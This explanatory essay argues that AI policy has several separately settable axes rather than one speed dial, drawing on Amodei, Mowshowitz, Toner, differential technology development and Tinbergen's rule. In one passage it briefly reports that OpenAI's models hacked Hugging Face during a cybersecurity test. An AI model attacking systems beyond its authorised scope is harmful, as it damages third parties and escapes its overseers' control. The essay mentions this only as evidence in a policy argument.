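# Why "fast or slow" misdescribes AI policy: separate choices about capability, deployment and regulation

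## What "fast" and "slow" can mean in AI policy

AI policy is the set of decisions by which governments and companies shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the public argument about it concerns speed, and a common demand is "we should slow AI down". Someone who says this could be asking for any of five policies:

- Companies should take longer to build more capable models.
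- Companies should hold back models they have already built, or offer them to fewer customers.
- Hospitals, schools, firms and households should take up AI more gradually.
- Every new model should have to pass tests or an outside audit, however quickly its developer built it.
- Regulators should tighten the rules for AI in particular fields, such as medicine or road transport.

A legislature could choose one of these and reject the rest. For instance, it could require audits of every new model and then pay hospitals to install the ones that pass. "Go faster" is just as ambiguous. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that things felt "surprisingly slow". The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) makes clear that he was talking about how quickly people were adopting AI, compared with what the technology could already do.

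### Five axes and who controls them

Here, an axis is a policy choice that someone can in principle make without deciding the others. The five policies above correspond to five axes: capability pace, release, adoption, safety requirements and sector rules.

Capability pace is how quickly frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time, improve. The companies that build them control this pace most directly, through their spending on research and training. Governments can influence it through computing power. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, suggested a limit on training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. Most researchers treat computation as a good proxy for a model's power, but it is a crude one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting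 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the same inputs can produce different capabilities, that developers are tempted to game thresholds, and that outsiders often cannot verify the inputs.

Even on this one axis, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses "slowing down dangerous AI" for three different things: less progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers have strong grounds to think them safe. Her list of methods also includes steps that people outside AI companies could take. Governments could restrict the production and trade of chips, funders could move their money, and journals could verify results without publishing the details.

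Release is a developer's decision about whether to let people outside the company use a model, and on what terms. A developer can keep a model inside its laboratory for some time and decides when to release it, unless a government steps in. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that the US government have the power to block a model's deployment if outside testing points to unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

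A policy can even widen access to AI models while slowing capability progress. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard sketched such a scheme in a post that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else got access to it. Howard wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That doesn't follow, because a runner-up with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. Howard does not want a slowdown and aimed the scheme at people who say they do, but it is still a coherent proposal for combining slower progress with wider access.

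Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the technology's spread through society. Customers control adoption, and governments can only influence their decisions, for example by funding worker training. *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, recommends such funding along with AI literacy, open data and energy infrastructure, all of which become more valuable as automation increases. For most countries, adoption matters more than developing frontier models. The economist Michael Spence observes that model development happens largely in the United States and China, whereas diffusion can happen everywhere. A government with no frontier company on its territory has little say over how fast capabilities advance, but a great deal over whether its hospitals and tax offices use AI.

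Safety requirements are conditions set by legislators, such as testing or outside audit, that a model or its developer must meet however fast development goes. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, is one of a group of transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Such a law changes how developers build but does not set a speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats how developers build as a separate question from whether they should build at all.

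A sector rule governs AI in one field, while a horizontal rule applies across all fields. Each field's regulators are in charge of its sector rules, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in American medicine. For example, the FDA could set a standard for accepting an AI system's prediction of a drug's toxicity in place of some animal tests, as Amodei recommends. That would speed up a use of AI without regulating any AI company.

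Using five axes is a matter of convenience. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) divides the subject differently, using dimensions such as centralised against decentralised authority, strong against minimal enforcement, and private leadership against shared control. Those dimensions suit questions about who should govern, but the five axes are more useful for questions about speed because each covers something a person might want to hurry or delay.

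Changing one axis can also move another, even when each can be set separately. This link is called a coupling. In another post that Willison quoted, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that frontier models cost an enormous amount to train and that developers earn back a significant part of that in the few months before competitors catch up. Each week of delay before release shortens that period. If Ball is right, a rule that only concerns release also reduces the money for training the next model, and so slows capability pace, whether or not anyone intended it.

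### Four stages of technological change

The axes roughly correspond to an older division of the subject into four stages, which Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor adapted from the theory of how innovations spread. The stages appear in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The table matches each stage to an axis and adds examples and measures from Narayanan's slides, where the last two stages are called "early adoption" and "adaptation".

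| Stage | What happens | Example | How researchers measure it | Axes that act on it most directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods that improve what AI can do | Large language models | Benchmark scores | Capability pace |
| Innovation | Companies turn those methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Release |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Adoption, sector rules |
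| Diffusion | Use spreads through society, which may require firms, norms and laws to change | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Adoption, sector rules |

In an example from a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the next version of a large language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. A better model does not by itself lead firms to adopt the tool.

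The stages do not match the axes exactly. Release falls between invention and innovation, because outside firms cannot build products on a model until its developer gives them access, though the developer can build its own. Safety requirements can apply at several stages, since a legislator can require tests before training, before release, or every year afterwards. The stages are useful mainly because each has its own limits on speed, so a policy that removes one limit leaves the others in place. Researchers crowd into the same few ideas. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell. Users need time to learn, and organisations and laws take longer to adapt.

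In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, also titled AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They conclude that policymakers have many points of leverage and need not worry as much about the speed of capability development. The first claim is doubtful. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test (discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, 2026). The harm came from the developer's own testing, so a rule about who may buy a model, or what a hospital may do with it, would have made no difference. The four stages are still a good description of how a technology spreads, but they do not show that policymakers can safely ignore the early ones.

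### One line from "accelerationist" to "decelerationist"

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has drawn the debate as a spectrum from "accelerationist" to "decelerationist." Many people see the debate this way. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two camps whose policies conflict directly, one that wants to slow or abandon development and one that wants to win a race against China. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) criticizes mainstream accounts for reducing a many-sided subject to a zero-sum game between safety and innovation.

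A single scale from slow to fast doesn't quite fit even the accelerationists. According to the Internet Governance Project, the camp that wants an AI race also wants tariffs and a systematic effort to handicap China's digital capabilities, which amounts to wanting faster AI at home and slower AI abroad.

The label "fast" or "slow" fails more plainly for someone who wants slower frontier development and faster medical use, as Amodei does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly, and also says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He wants to shorten the seven or eight years that a drug candidate typically spends in the regulatory pipeline. He wrote in June that for downstream uses of AI, "in contrast to AI itself", he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss important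 risks.

| Axis | What Amodei proposed in 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability pace | Companies improve their models more slowly | Slower |
| Release | Government can block or reverse the release of a model that fails testing | Slower for some models |
| Adoption | People try AI in as many new ways as possible; tax incentives reward employers who avoid layoffs | Faster, with a brake on job losses |
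| Safety requirements | Third parties test every model above a threshold of computation | Stricter |
| Sector rules | Drug regulators accept AI modelling in place of some experiments | Faster |

Amodei strongly supports both faster drug approval and mandatory testing, so no single position on a line from decelerationist to accelerationist describes his views. Placing him near the decelerationist end would suggest that he wants slower drug approval, while placing him near the other end would suggest that he opposes mandatory testing. A reader would take a position in the middle to mean that he is lukewarm about both.

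Simple arithmetic shows why no better placement exists. We can give each person two scores between −1 (slower) and +1 (faster), with *c* for frontier development and *m* for medical use, and place them on the line at the average, (*c* + *m*)/2. Amodei, at (−1, +1), scores 0. Someone who wants faster frontier development and slower medical use, at (+1, −1), disagrees with him on both questions and also scores 0. So does a person with no view on either. Weighting one question more heavily only changes which people share a position, because different pairs of scores can still have the same weighted average.

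If everyone who wanted a faster frontier also wanted faster medicine, and to the same degree, then *m* would equal *c* and the line would lose no information. So the objection to Thierer's picture depends partly on how many people hold mixed views. Amodei is not the only person who does. In 2026 a group of researchers and policy specialists signed a letter about preparing for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development. In the exchange that Mowshowitz collected, supporters wrote that nearly all the signers want better chatbots, doctors and science. That is the impression of people involved in the argument, and a survey would be better evidence.

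Classifying people is also easier than describing the choices a government has. A line from slow to fast can misplace Amodei and still describe the choice a legislature faces, if politics can only speed up or slow down technological progress as a whole. That claim, the one-dial view, is about what governments can do, so a table of one man's opinions can't refute it.

### History of the vocabulary

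The present vocabulary took hold between 2022 and 2023. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement for unrestricted technological progress. Nadia Asparouhova recalls in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* that the first reactions were mixed and several people asked what the term meant. Supporters began calling their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. Few of those opponents were asking for a slowdown at the time, and Grace complained in December 2022 that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. In October the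 venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered the pessimists with a manifesto. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* summarizes it as demanding accelerated "development and adoption" of new technologies, a phrase that combines separate choices about capability and deployment.

The letter was more precise than the debate that followed it. Its signers said they did not want "a pause on AI development in general", and the institute added nine days later that systems already on the market could stay there and that the request concerned a very small pool of companies. The signers wanted a temporary halt to capability advances and new requirements for safety protocols audited by outside experts, but they did not ask anyone to stop using AI. The companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) six months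 later that executives felt locked in a "race to the bottom".

### The argument in premises

The case for several axes, and against a single speed setting, runs as follows.

1. Someone can set each axis without fixing the others.
2. Going faster brings different benefits and harms on different axes.
3. Therefore a single speed setting loses information that a decision about AI needs.

The conclusion depends on both premises. If the axes always moved together, choosing a speed for one would set the speed for all, and describing them separately would make no practical difference. If every axis brought the same benefits and harms, there would be no reason to want different speeds.

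"Can set" in the first premise can mean technical, legal or political ability. An engineer may know how to limit training runs while no law permits the limit, and a legislature may have the legal power to impose it but never get the votes. The one-dial view is an objection to the first premise in the political sense.

Another challenge comes from people who think that oversight always slows AI development, so safety requirements and the pace of capability progress can't be chosen separately. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that each extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk oversight could remove. The paper counters this view with research in which well-designed regulation often helped innovation. Much of that research concerns environmental rules, so its bearing on AI is indirect. It also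 doesn't show that regulation and progress are independent, since a rule that speeds up progress still affects it. But it does undermine the idea that every gain in safety brings a loss of speed at a fixed rate.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument.

| Evidence | Claim it tests | Finding that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| How voters and legislators treat technology | Someone can set the axes separately | Efforts to move one axis end up moving all of them |
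| Economic models of risky technology | One setting loses information that a decision needs | A single control does as well as several |
| Measurements of capability and use over time | Someone can set the axes separately | Use follows capability after a short and steady lag |
| Proposals to slow frontier development | Someone can set the axes separately | No workable version spares ordinary uses of AI |
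| AI systems that help to build AI | Someone can set the axes separately | Using the best models and improving them become the same activity |
| Laws and decisions in the United States, the European Union and China | Someone can set the axes separately | Governments loosen or tighten everything together |
| Driverless cars, cancer screening and classrooms | Benefits and harms differ between axes | The same speed turns out best in every field |

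Most of this evidence concerns whether the axes can be separated, which is a matter of degree. A delayed release that costs a developer some weeks of revenue ties capability to deployment only loosely, and a government could offset the loss with a subsidy. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same, could tie them much more tightly. A company in that position advances the frontier by using its own best model, and rules about customers would not cover that use.

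## The argument that politics offers only one dial

"The Dial of Progress", a 2023 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the fullest account of the one-dial view, though he only half accepts it. He wrote it because Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, and Marc Andreessen, both of whom he admired, seemed to be arguing unusually badly about AI. Cowen had responded to a public letter on the risk of human extinction from AI, and Andreessen had published a post on AI's dangers and benefits. Mowshowitz considered both men intelligent and well-meaning, so he looked for an explanation other than error. He theorized that neither believed public debate could handle a qualified argument.

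### Steps of the argument

Mowshowitz attributes roughly this reasoning to Cowen, Andreessen and others who think like them:

1. The permissions and vetoes that a society places on AI, energy, housing and everything else act together as one dial.
2. Turning the dial up brings growth and new technology, along with accidents and lost jobs. Turning it down prevents some harms, but a society that keeps doing so will decline.
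3. The ideal policy would be fast progress almost everywhere, with a narrow exception to guard against extinction.
4. Public debate can't carry such a narrow exception. People hear a warning about AI as a warning about progress, and the rules that follow protect established companies and obstruct everyday uses without reducing the real danger.
5. So anyone who wants progress should praise it in public, and should judge an argument by whether it moves the dial up, even if the argument is inaccurate.

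The conclusion applies only to public speech. Someone who accepts all five steps can still fund technical safety research, which Cowen has supported, or try to persuade officials in private. On this view, narrow policies are possible as long as they get little public attention.

This is a theory about other people's motives, and the evidence for it is uneven. Cowen said something very close to the fourth step during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Mowshowitz has no comparable statement from Andreessen. They may both think the danger from AI is small, in which case they have no exception to keep quiet about. The economist Robin Hanson doesn't need an exception either. He wants the dial turned all the way up and accepts that machines may replace biological humans, because he regards such machines as our descendants.

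The first step is also too strong. Mowshowitz himself remarks that believers in the dial are losing in most fields and have turned to AI as their last best hope. If a country can restrict housing and energy heavily while leaving AI almost free, its settings already differ between fields. This objection does not rule out the weaker claim that a campaign for limits in one field makes limits in other fields more likely.

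The important question is how much more likely a limit on frontier AI makes restrictions in other fields, and we can express the answer as a number. Let *k* be the spillover, the share of a new restriction's force that carries over to fields nobody meant to restrict. Let *B* be the benefit of limiting frontier AI and *C* the harm of restricting everything else just as tightly. A campaign for the limit is worth running if *B* > *kC*. If *B* is 10 and *C* is 40, for example, the campaign does more good than harm only if *k* is below a quarter. People who think politics offers only one dial put *k* close to 1, while people who believe in separate axes put it close to 0.

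The size of *B* matters too. A person who thinks unrestrained AI will probably kill everyone may consider the campaign worthwhile even at *k* = 1. Two people who agree completely about how politics works can therefore still disagree about whether to warn the public.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Mowshowitz's main example is the pandemic. Governments could have weighed each measure separately, comparing the infections it prevented with its drawbacks, and changed course as they learned more. As he remembers it, most of the argument was between people who always wanted more restrictions and people who always wanted fewer.

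Cowen had defended this picture of politics at the time. Hanson had proposed that governments let small groups of people deliberately infect themselves and then isolate, to reduce the total harm from the virus. On 31 March 2020, Hanson complained that Cowen had attached his name to an article about the Netherlands, where a weak lockdown was letting large numbers of people catch the disease. Cowen edited the post but held that Hanson's scheme would amount to the same thing in practice. When Hanson asked whether merely allowing small groups this freedom would lead governments to let the virus spread unchecked, Cowen thought it would. "Only a very blunt set of messages can be sent," he wrote, which he attributed to public choice, the branch of economics that treats voters and officials as people with interests of their own.

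The exchange is good evidence of what Cowen believed, but it doesn't show that he was right. Mowshowitz gives counterexamples. Over time, people came to distinguish outdoor from indoor gatherings, worried less about contaminated surfaces, and recognised that singing was especially risky. He credits those willing to support a sensible version of a measure and oppose a foolish one. But he also says many people eventually decided that a worthwhile version of suppression had existed, that governments were never going to deliver it, and that fewer restrictions would have been better than the ones they got. Those people came to the one-dial view through experience.

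The comparison with the pandemic is weaker for limits on the largest training runs. Pandemic rules had to be simple enough for everyone to follow, but these limits only have to reach a few companies, whose lawyers can interpret detailed rules. Cowen's problem with blunt messages is therefore more serious for adoption, which involves millions of users, than for the pace of capability development. The problem still applies to capability, because legislators need public support to pass a detailed rule.

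### What Mowshowitz accepts and what his readers rejected

Mowshowitz agrees that the dial "somewhat exists". If he controlled it, he would turn it up as far as is realistic, even though he thinks AI might kill everyone. He expects that a prosperous society with something to look forward to would make better decisions about AI, and that its people would feel freer to object when something seemed wrong. He adds that if AI capabilities and everything else had separate dials, rapid progress in everything else would ease the pressure to race ahead on AI.

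He rejects the fifth step because preventing a catastrophe depends on getting the details of a rule right, and people who don't care whether their arguments are accurate are unlikely to find those details. He proposes a bargain in which people worried about extinction would campaign for progress in housing, energy and medicine, and believers in the dial would shift their campaigning to those subjects and stop attacking AI warnings with arguments they know to be poor. He also likes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that developers put about as much money and effort into safety as into basic capabilities, which would demand more safety work without setting a speed for AI development.

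Some readers of the essay rejected more of the theory. One commenter called it a story that clever people tell themselves to excuse crude messages, and gave masks as an example. Officials told the public that masks didn't work, when the fuller message was that supplies were short and hospital staff needed them most. Later the message was that masks did work, when the evidence was incomplete but suggested they probably helped. The commenter thought that ordinary people could have understood the fuller messages, but that elites on both sides assumed they couldn't and simplified their statements until they were wrong.

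Either account would explain why a debate is crude, so we can't tell from the crudeness alone which is correct. They differ about what would happen if prominent people started to qualify what they say. A writer who does this alone may well be misunderstood, because listeners have learned to sort every statement into one of two camps. If many did it, listeners would have a reason to pay attention to the qualifications. Each speaker could therefore be limited to one dial, and that limit could still disappear once enough speakers stopped believing in it. The pandemic examples of outdoor gatherings and singing suggest that this sometimes happens, though slowly.

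Another commenter agreed that mass movements are hard to aim at precise targets, but thought that a popular movement to shut down AI might form whether or not specialists wanted one. If specialists stay out to protect the dial, the movement could demand something cruder than it would have with their help. That is a problem for the fifth step even if the fourth is true.

### Dynamism and stasis

Several writers have tried to replace the question of speed with a better one. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025) took her question from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Thierer, who drew the spectrum from accelerationist to decelerationist, had recommended the book to her. Postrel contrasts dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, a world that people regulate and engineer for stability and control.

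Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks this contrast explains why critics of AI safety so often misdescribe it. They call its supporters hostile to technology or afraid of risk. The people she knows in the field are early adopters who like long-shot bets. What the critics really dislike, she suggests, is the field's taste for control from above. Her examples include:

- a much-read paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers worldwide surveillance as a defence against inventions that could destroy civilisation
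- the common assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be safer
- a brief push in 2023 to make companies obtain a licence before training frontier models.

Toner co-organised two workshops on licensing that August, which concluded it wasn't feasible at the time. Some other safety policies fit dynamism well. Transparency rules give people information to act on as they see fit, outside audits make a company's promises more credible, and openly available models let many people test and study AI. For frontier models, though, she wants some precaution before a developer releases one openly.

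Suppose a licence and an audit each delay a new model by a month. A scale from slow to fast treats them as the same policy. In Toner's terms they are quite different, because a licence requires the developer to get permission from a central authority, while an audit can leave the decision with the developer and give everyone else better grounds for judging that decision. The difference also matters for the five axes, since both measures are safety requirements.

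Toner doesn't treat dynamism as an argument against worrying about AI. A world where AI systems had killed or disempowered everyone would not be dynamic in any sense she cares about, even if the AI systems were still active, and neither would one where a few people used AI to hold on to power. She uses the contrast to criticise some solutions without dismissing the problem, and says she doesn't have a full set of solutions herself.

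David Manheim, a researcher who writes about cooperation and AI risk, replied that the choice between dynamism and stasis is still too simple. He separates building from transforming. Building means more housing, energy and transport, and he thinks governments should mostly get out of its way. Transforming means advancing a technology, such as AI or synthetic biology, that could change how all of society works. He thinks people who are for or against "progress" lump the two together. He also rejects a medium speed as a compromise, because it would hold back useful construction and still allow reckless research.

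His argument rests on a point from game theory. People learn to cooperate when they meet repeatedly under stable rules, since each can punish or reward what the other did last time. If the rules and rewards keep changing, they can't tell which strategy will work, or even whether they are still playing the same game. Postrel wants people to make lasting commitments and create their own local rules, and both take time. Very rapid change at the AI frontier could therefore undermine the dynamism she values everywhere else.

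On the dial Mowshowitz described, more progress in one place means more progress in general. If Manheim is right, moving too fast in one place can instead make progress harder elsewhere, so a supporter of dynamism might have to slow frontier AI development to preserve dynamism.

It is hard to know in advance which technologies will transform society. Manheim gives the example of the car, which made it easier for young people to meet away from their families and neighbours, and so helped bring about the sexual revolution. A regulator in 1910 would surely have classed cars only as transport. Manheim argues that the wider a technology's immediate effects, the less predictable its eventual ones. That is reasonable guidance for an extreme case such as smarter-than-human AI, but it would not help much with a new medical AI model.

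### Steering and sequencing

A more practical suggestion is to decide which technologies should come first. A commenter made it on the Progress Forum, a website for people who study technological and economic progress, in reply to the post *Why slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress*. The post argued that faster progress must be safer, because inventing the seat belt ten years earlier would have saved thousands of lives. The commenter answered that not every invention is like the seat belt. Society should steer and sequence progress, by giving safety tests as much time as they need and no more, and by including safety measures in the first version of a product. This slows progress only in the way that clinical trials slow new drugs.

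The post's author replied that one technology rarely gets far ahead of the rest, because innovation in each field depends on innovation in others. The Romans, for example, could not have had a Manhattan Project. This is also a one-dial argument, but about research rather than politics. The commenter pointed out that cars had been on sale for decades before seat belts were common. General scientific progress evidently hadn't made cars and their safety equipment develop at the same pace. The two eventually largely agreed, since the author also wanted safety technology to arrive sooner.

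The established name for this idea is differential technological development. Michael Nielsen (2024) defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The practice may be much older. Anders Sandberg begins *Differential Technology Development* with the Mohists, a school of ancient Chinese thinkers who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a recent version. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Nielsen says Buterin's position can't be reduced to "slow down" or "go faster".

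A single dial that shifts every technology by the same number of years can't shorten the gap between a dangerous technology and the defence against it. Suppose that the dangerous technology will arrive in five years and the defence in eight, which leaves three years of exposure. If a government delays both by ten years, they arrive in years 15 and 18, and the exposure is still three years. If it instead speeds up only the defence by four years, the defence arrives in year 4, a year before the dangerous technology.

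An across-the-board delay could still be worthwhile for other reasons. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the reasons for wanting a technology to arrive later, because each calls for a different policy. The table adds biotechnology examples that a reader of the essay suggested.

| Reason for delay | What has to happen | Example | Policy it supports |
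|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | A defence arrives before the danger | Laboratories get good screening tools before cheap desktop DNA printers | Speed up the defence |
| Gradualness | The technology improves in small steps | Scientists release a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, and have time to observe it | Slow down after a large advance |
| Distance from now | Society gets more years to prepare | The public discusses inheritable changes to human genes before anyone makes them | Slow the whole technology |

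The essay notes that delaying AI is a less targeted protection than choosing the order of developments, but also a less brittle one. Extra years help with dangers nobody has thought of, and they give laws and social norms time to develop. Many people who ask for slower AI seem to want this general preparation, which is the reason for slowing down that a single dial serves best.

Differential development only partly gets round the one-dial view. Anyone with money can pay for a defence without asking the public to accept a restriction, and praising a new vaccine means praising progress. But holding back a dangerous technology usually takes rules, or at least agreement among the people who could build it, and Cowen's objection applies in full there. In the best-known case of successful restraint, genetic engineers in the 1970s voluntarily stopped certain types of experiment for about eight months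 while they organised the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they worked out safety procedures. However, they were a small professional group and could agree among themselves without persuading voters.

### Government use of AI

The choice between fast and slow also appears in debates about a single part of AI policy, such as government adoption. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob (2025) warns that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies. A growing gap could leave the government unable to respond to serious dangers from AI and could weaken trust in democratic institutions. Yet she calls the question of whether to speed up or slow down government adoption "oversimplified and impractical". She expects steady adoption to be much safer than a sudden rush, which would leave agencies less time for testing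 and security. Agencies that adopt AI slowly now may be forced into such a rush later.

One critic of the report said that most of it seems to argue for speeding up. His more important objection was that adoption affects the other axes. Officials who depend on AI systems would hurt themselves by restricting the companies that supply them, just as Microsoft can get away with bad practices because government offices rely so heavily on its software. Revenue from government contracts also helps AI companies pay for more capable models. Vaintrob recognizes that adoption could dull officials' sense of the risks, but points out that a government without its own AI expertise may be unable to check companies' claims about their safety tests.

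This is a better reason to expect coupling than anything about public messages, because it would apply even if every voter understood every detail. But it doesn't produce a single dial, because greater government use of AI could make regulators both more reluctant to act and more competent when they do. Neither Vaintrob nor her critic measures which effect is larger. A rule that the agency auditing AI companies can't depend on just one of them would reduce the reluctance and keep much of the added competence.

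### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Anton Leicht's *A Moving Target*, written the next day, describes weeks of intense debate and a coalition that stretched from Marjorie Taylor Greene, a right-wing Republican representative, to Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democratic senator. He thought the fight had been much closer than the final count suggests.

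Postrel's single line from dynamism to stasis also predicts this kind of coalition, so the coalition doesn't prove that AI politics has many dimensions. She found that in the 1990s, people on the right who feared for national sovereignty joined people on the left who cared about social justice in opposing free trade. Greene and Warren could likewise belong to opposite parties but sit at the same end of a single line. Their alliance shows that the line from left to right is a poor guide to AI policy, but a different line might do better.

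The tally is even less informative about the dial. Ninety-nine senators voted the same way, and we would need to see them disagree to learn whether their views on several questions move together. The vote was also about who may make rules. A senator could have voted to remove the moratorium because she wanted strict limits on frontier models, wanted her state to protect children from chatbots, or thought Congress shouldn't overrule states at all. The vote left states with the powers they already had and didn't require anyone to slow down, and federal action on AI later took other forms.

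Leicht's position is a small piece of evidence against the one-dial view. He was glad the moratorium failed, but he also thought it was too early for comprehensive AI regulation because nobody could predict what kind of system the rules would have to cover. In the meantime, he favoured transparency rules and a more capable government. Placing him on a line from more to less regulation would mean ignoring one of these opinions.

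Leicht explains more convincingly than Mowshowitz why narrow proposals struggle. He blames what politicians get credit for, which would be a problem even if voters understood every qualification. A politician who wants to make AI her issue needs a solution as large as the problem she describes. Calling AI the riskiest technology in history and then asking for a reporting requirement makes a weak campaign. Conditional laws, which take effect only once AI passes some threshold, have a similar defect, because a lawmaker who works on them now may have nothing to show for years. Leicht thinks such laws suit subjects few voters follow, which resembles the private route that believers in the single dial leave open.

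Some of Leicht's readers disagreed, and he conceded that many potential supporters would prefer the most modest proposal available. Later in 2025, California enacted SB 53, a transparency law of the modest kind he thought would be hard to champion. This rules out the strict version of the fourth step, that narrow policies can never succeed, though one state law can't show that they usually do.

### What opinion polls can test

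A poll that asks whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly can't show whether the public thinks in terms of one dial, because the question only allows answers on a single scale.

The word "developing" is also ambiguous. A parent who dislikes chatbots in schools and an engineer who fears the next frontier model would both say "too fast", although the parent is thinking of adoption and the engineer of how quickly capabilities advance. Someone who wants slower frontier research and faster medical use has to choose a single answer. A question about whether AI threatens human survival would be about a specific danger but wouldn't show which policy people want, since someone who is very concerned might want audits, a pause, or more money for safety research.

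A better survey would ask the same people separate questions about each axis. Should companies take longer to build more capable models? Should hospitals adopt AI faster? Should every new model pass an outside audit? Researchers could then run a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of attitudes behind many answers. If one attitude to progress explained nearly all of the pattern, researchers could make a good guess at someone's answer about hospitals from their answer about building more capable models. That guess would often be wrong if it took several attitudes to explain the pattern.

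Even that would only describe current opinions, whereas the one-dial view is about what happens when somebody gives a warning. To test it, researchers could show a warning about extinction from AI to a randomly chosen half of a large sample and an unrelated article to the other half, then ask everyone about both limits on frontier models and medical AI. If the warning raised support for frontier limits by ten percentage points and lowered support for medical AI by eight, the spillover in public opinion would be 0.8, and Cowen would have good reason to worry about blunt messages. If support for medical AI fell by only one point, the spillover would be 0.1, and an advocate could warn about frontier models without much loss of support for medical AI.

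## When one control is enough: economic models

A survey could measure how much a warning about frontier models affects opinions about medical AI, but it couldn't show whether a government gains anything by controlling the two separately, because that also depends on how much good and harm each one does. Since the 1950s, economists have studied the more general question of how many controls a government needs to achieve its goals.

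### Tinbergen's rule

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen distinguished targets, the results a government wants, from instruments, the things it can set directly. Low unemployment is a target and a tax rate is an instrument. Economists normally take the instruments as given and calculate the results. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952), Tinbergen reversed the calculation. The government chooses the results, and the economist solves a set of equations for the instruments.

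Under Tinbergen's rule, which follows from counting equations and unknowns, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. With too few instruments, its policy is inconsistent, because hitting one target generally means missing another. If it has more than it needs, its policy is indeterminate until it specifies its goals more exactly. Someone who wants slower frontier development and faster hospital adoption has two targets, so a single setting for the speed of AI will generally not be enough.

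Most instruments affect more than one target, which is what coupling means in the algebra. Suppose a government wants to lower the pace of capability progress by 10 points and raise hospital adoption by 5 (the numbers are invented). It can limit training runs, with strictness *L*, and subsidise hospitals, with generosity *S*. Stricter limits also reduce adoption a little, because hospitals get worse products. Subsidies also speed up capability progress a little, because developers earn more.

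- Change in capability pace = −*L* + 0.2*S*
- Change in adoption = −0.3*L* + *S*

The side effects raise the settings the government needs from 10 to about 11.7 for *L* and from 5 to about 8.5 for *S*. This makes the policy more expensive, but the government can still reach both targets.

A government can't control capability pace and adoption separately if both of its instruments change them in the same proportion. Suppose a unit of subsidy raised adoption by only 0.06. Adoption would then always change by 0.3 times the change in capability pace, so slowing the frontier by 10 points would cut adoption by 3, whatever mix of instruments the government chose. Economists call such instruments collinear. The government effectively has only one instrument, as it also would if the one-dial view is right.

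Some policy instruments are collinear. Tobin (1990), in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, argued that the two standard ways of managing demand, fiscal and monetary policy, can't deliver both full employment and stable prices, because they affect those two targets in nearly the same way. But the mix of the two does change how a country's output is divided between investment and consumption. So a pair of instruments can be collinear for some targets and separate for others. For example, a limit on training and a delay before release might have similar effects on a developer's revenue but very different effects on the risk of an accident inside its laboratory.

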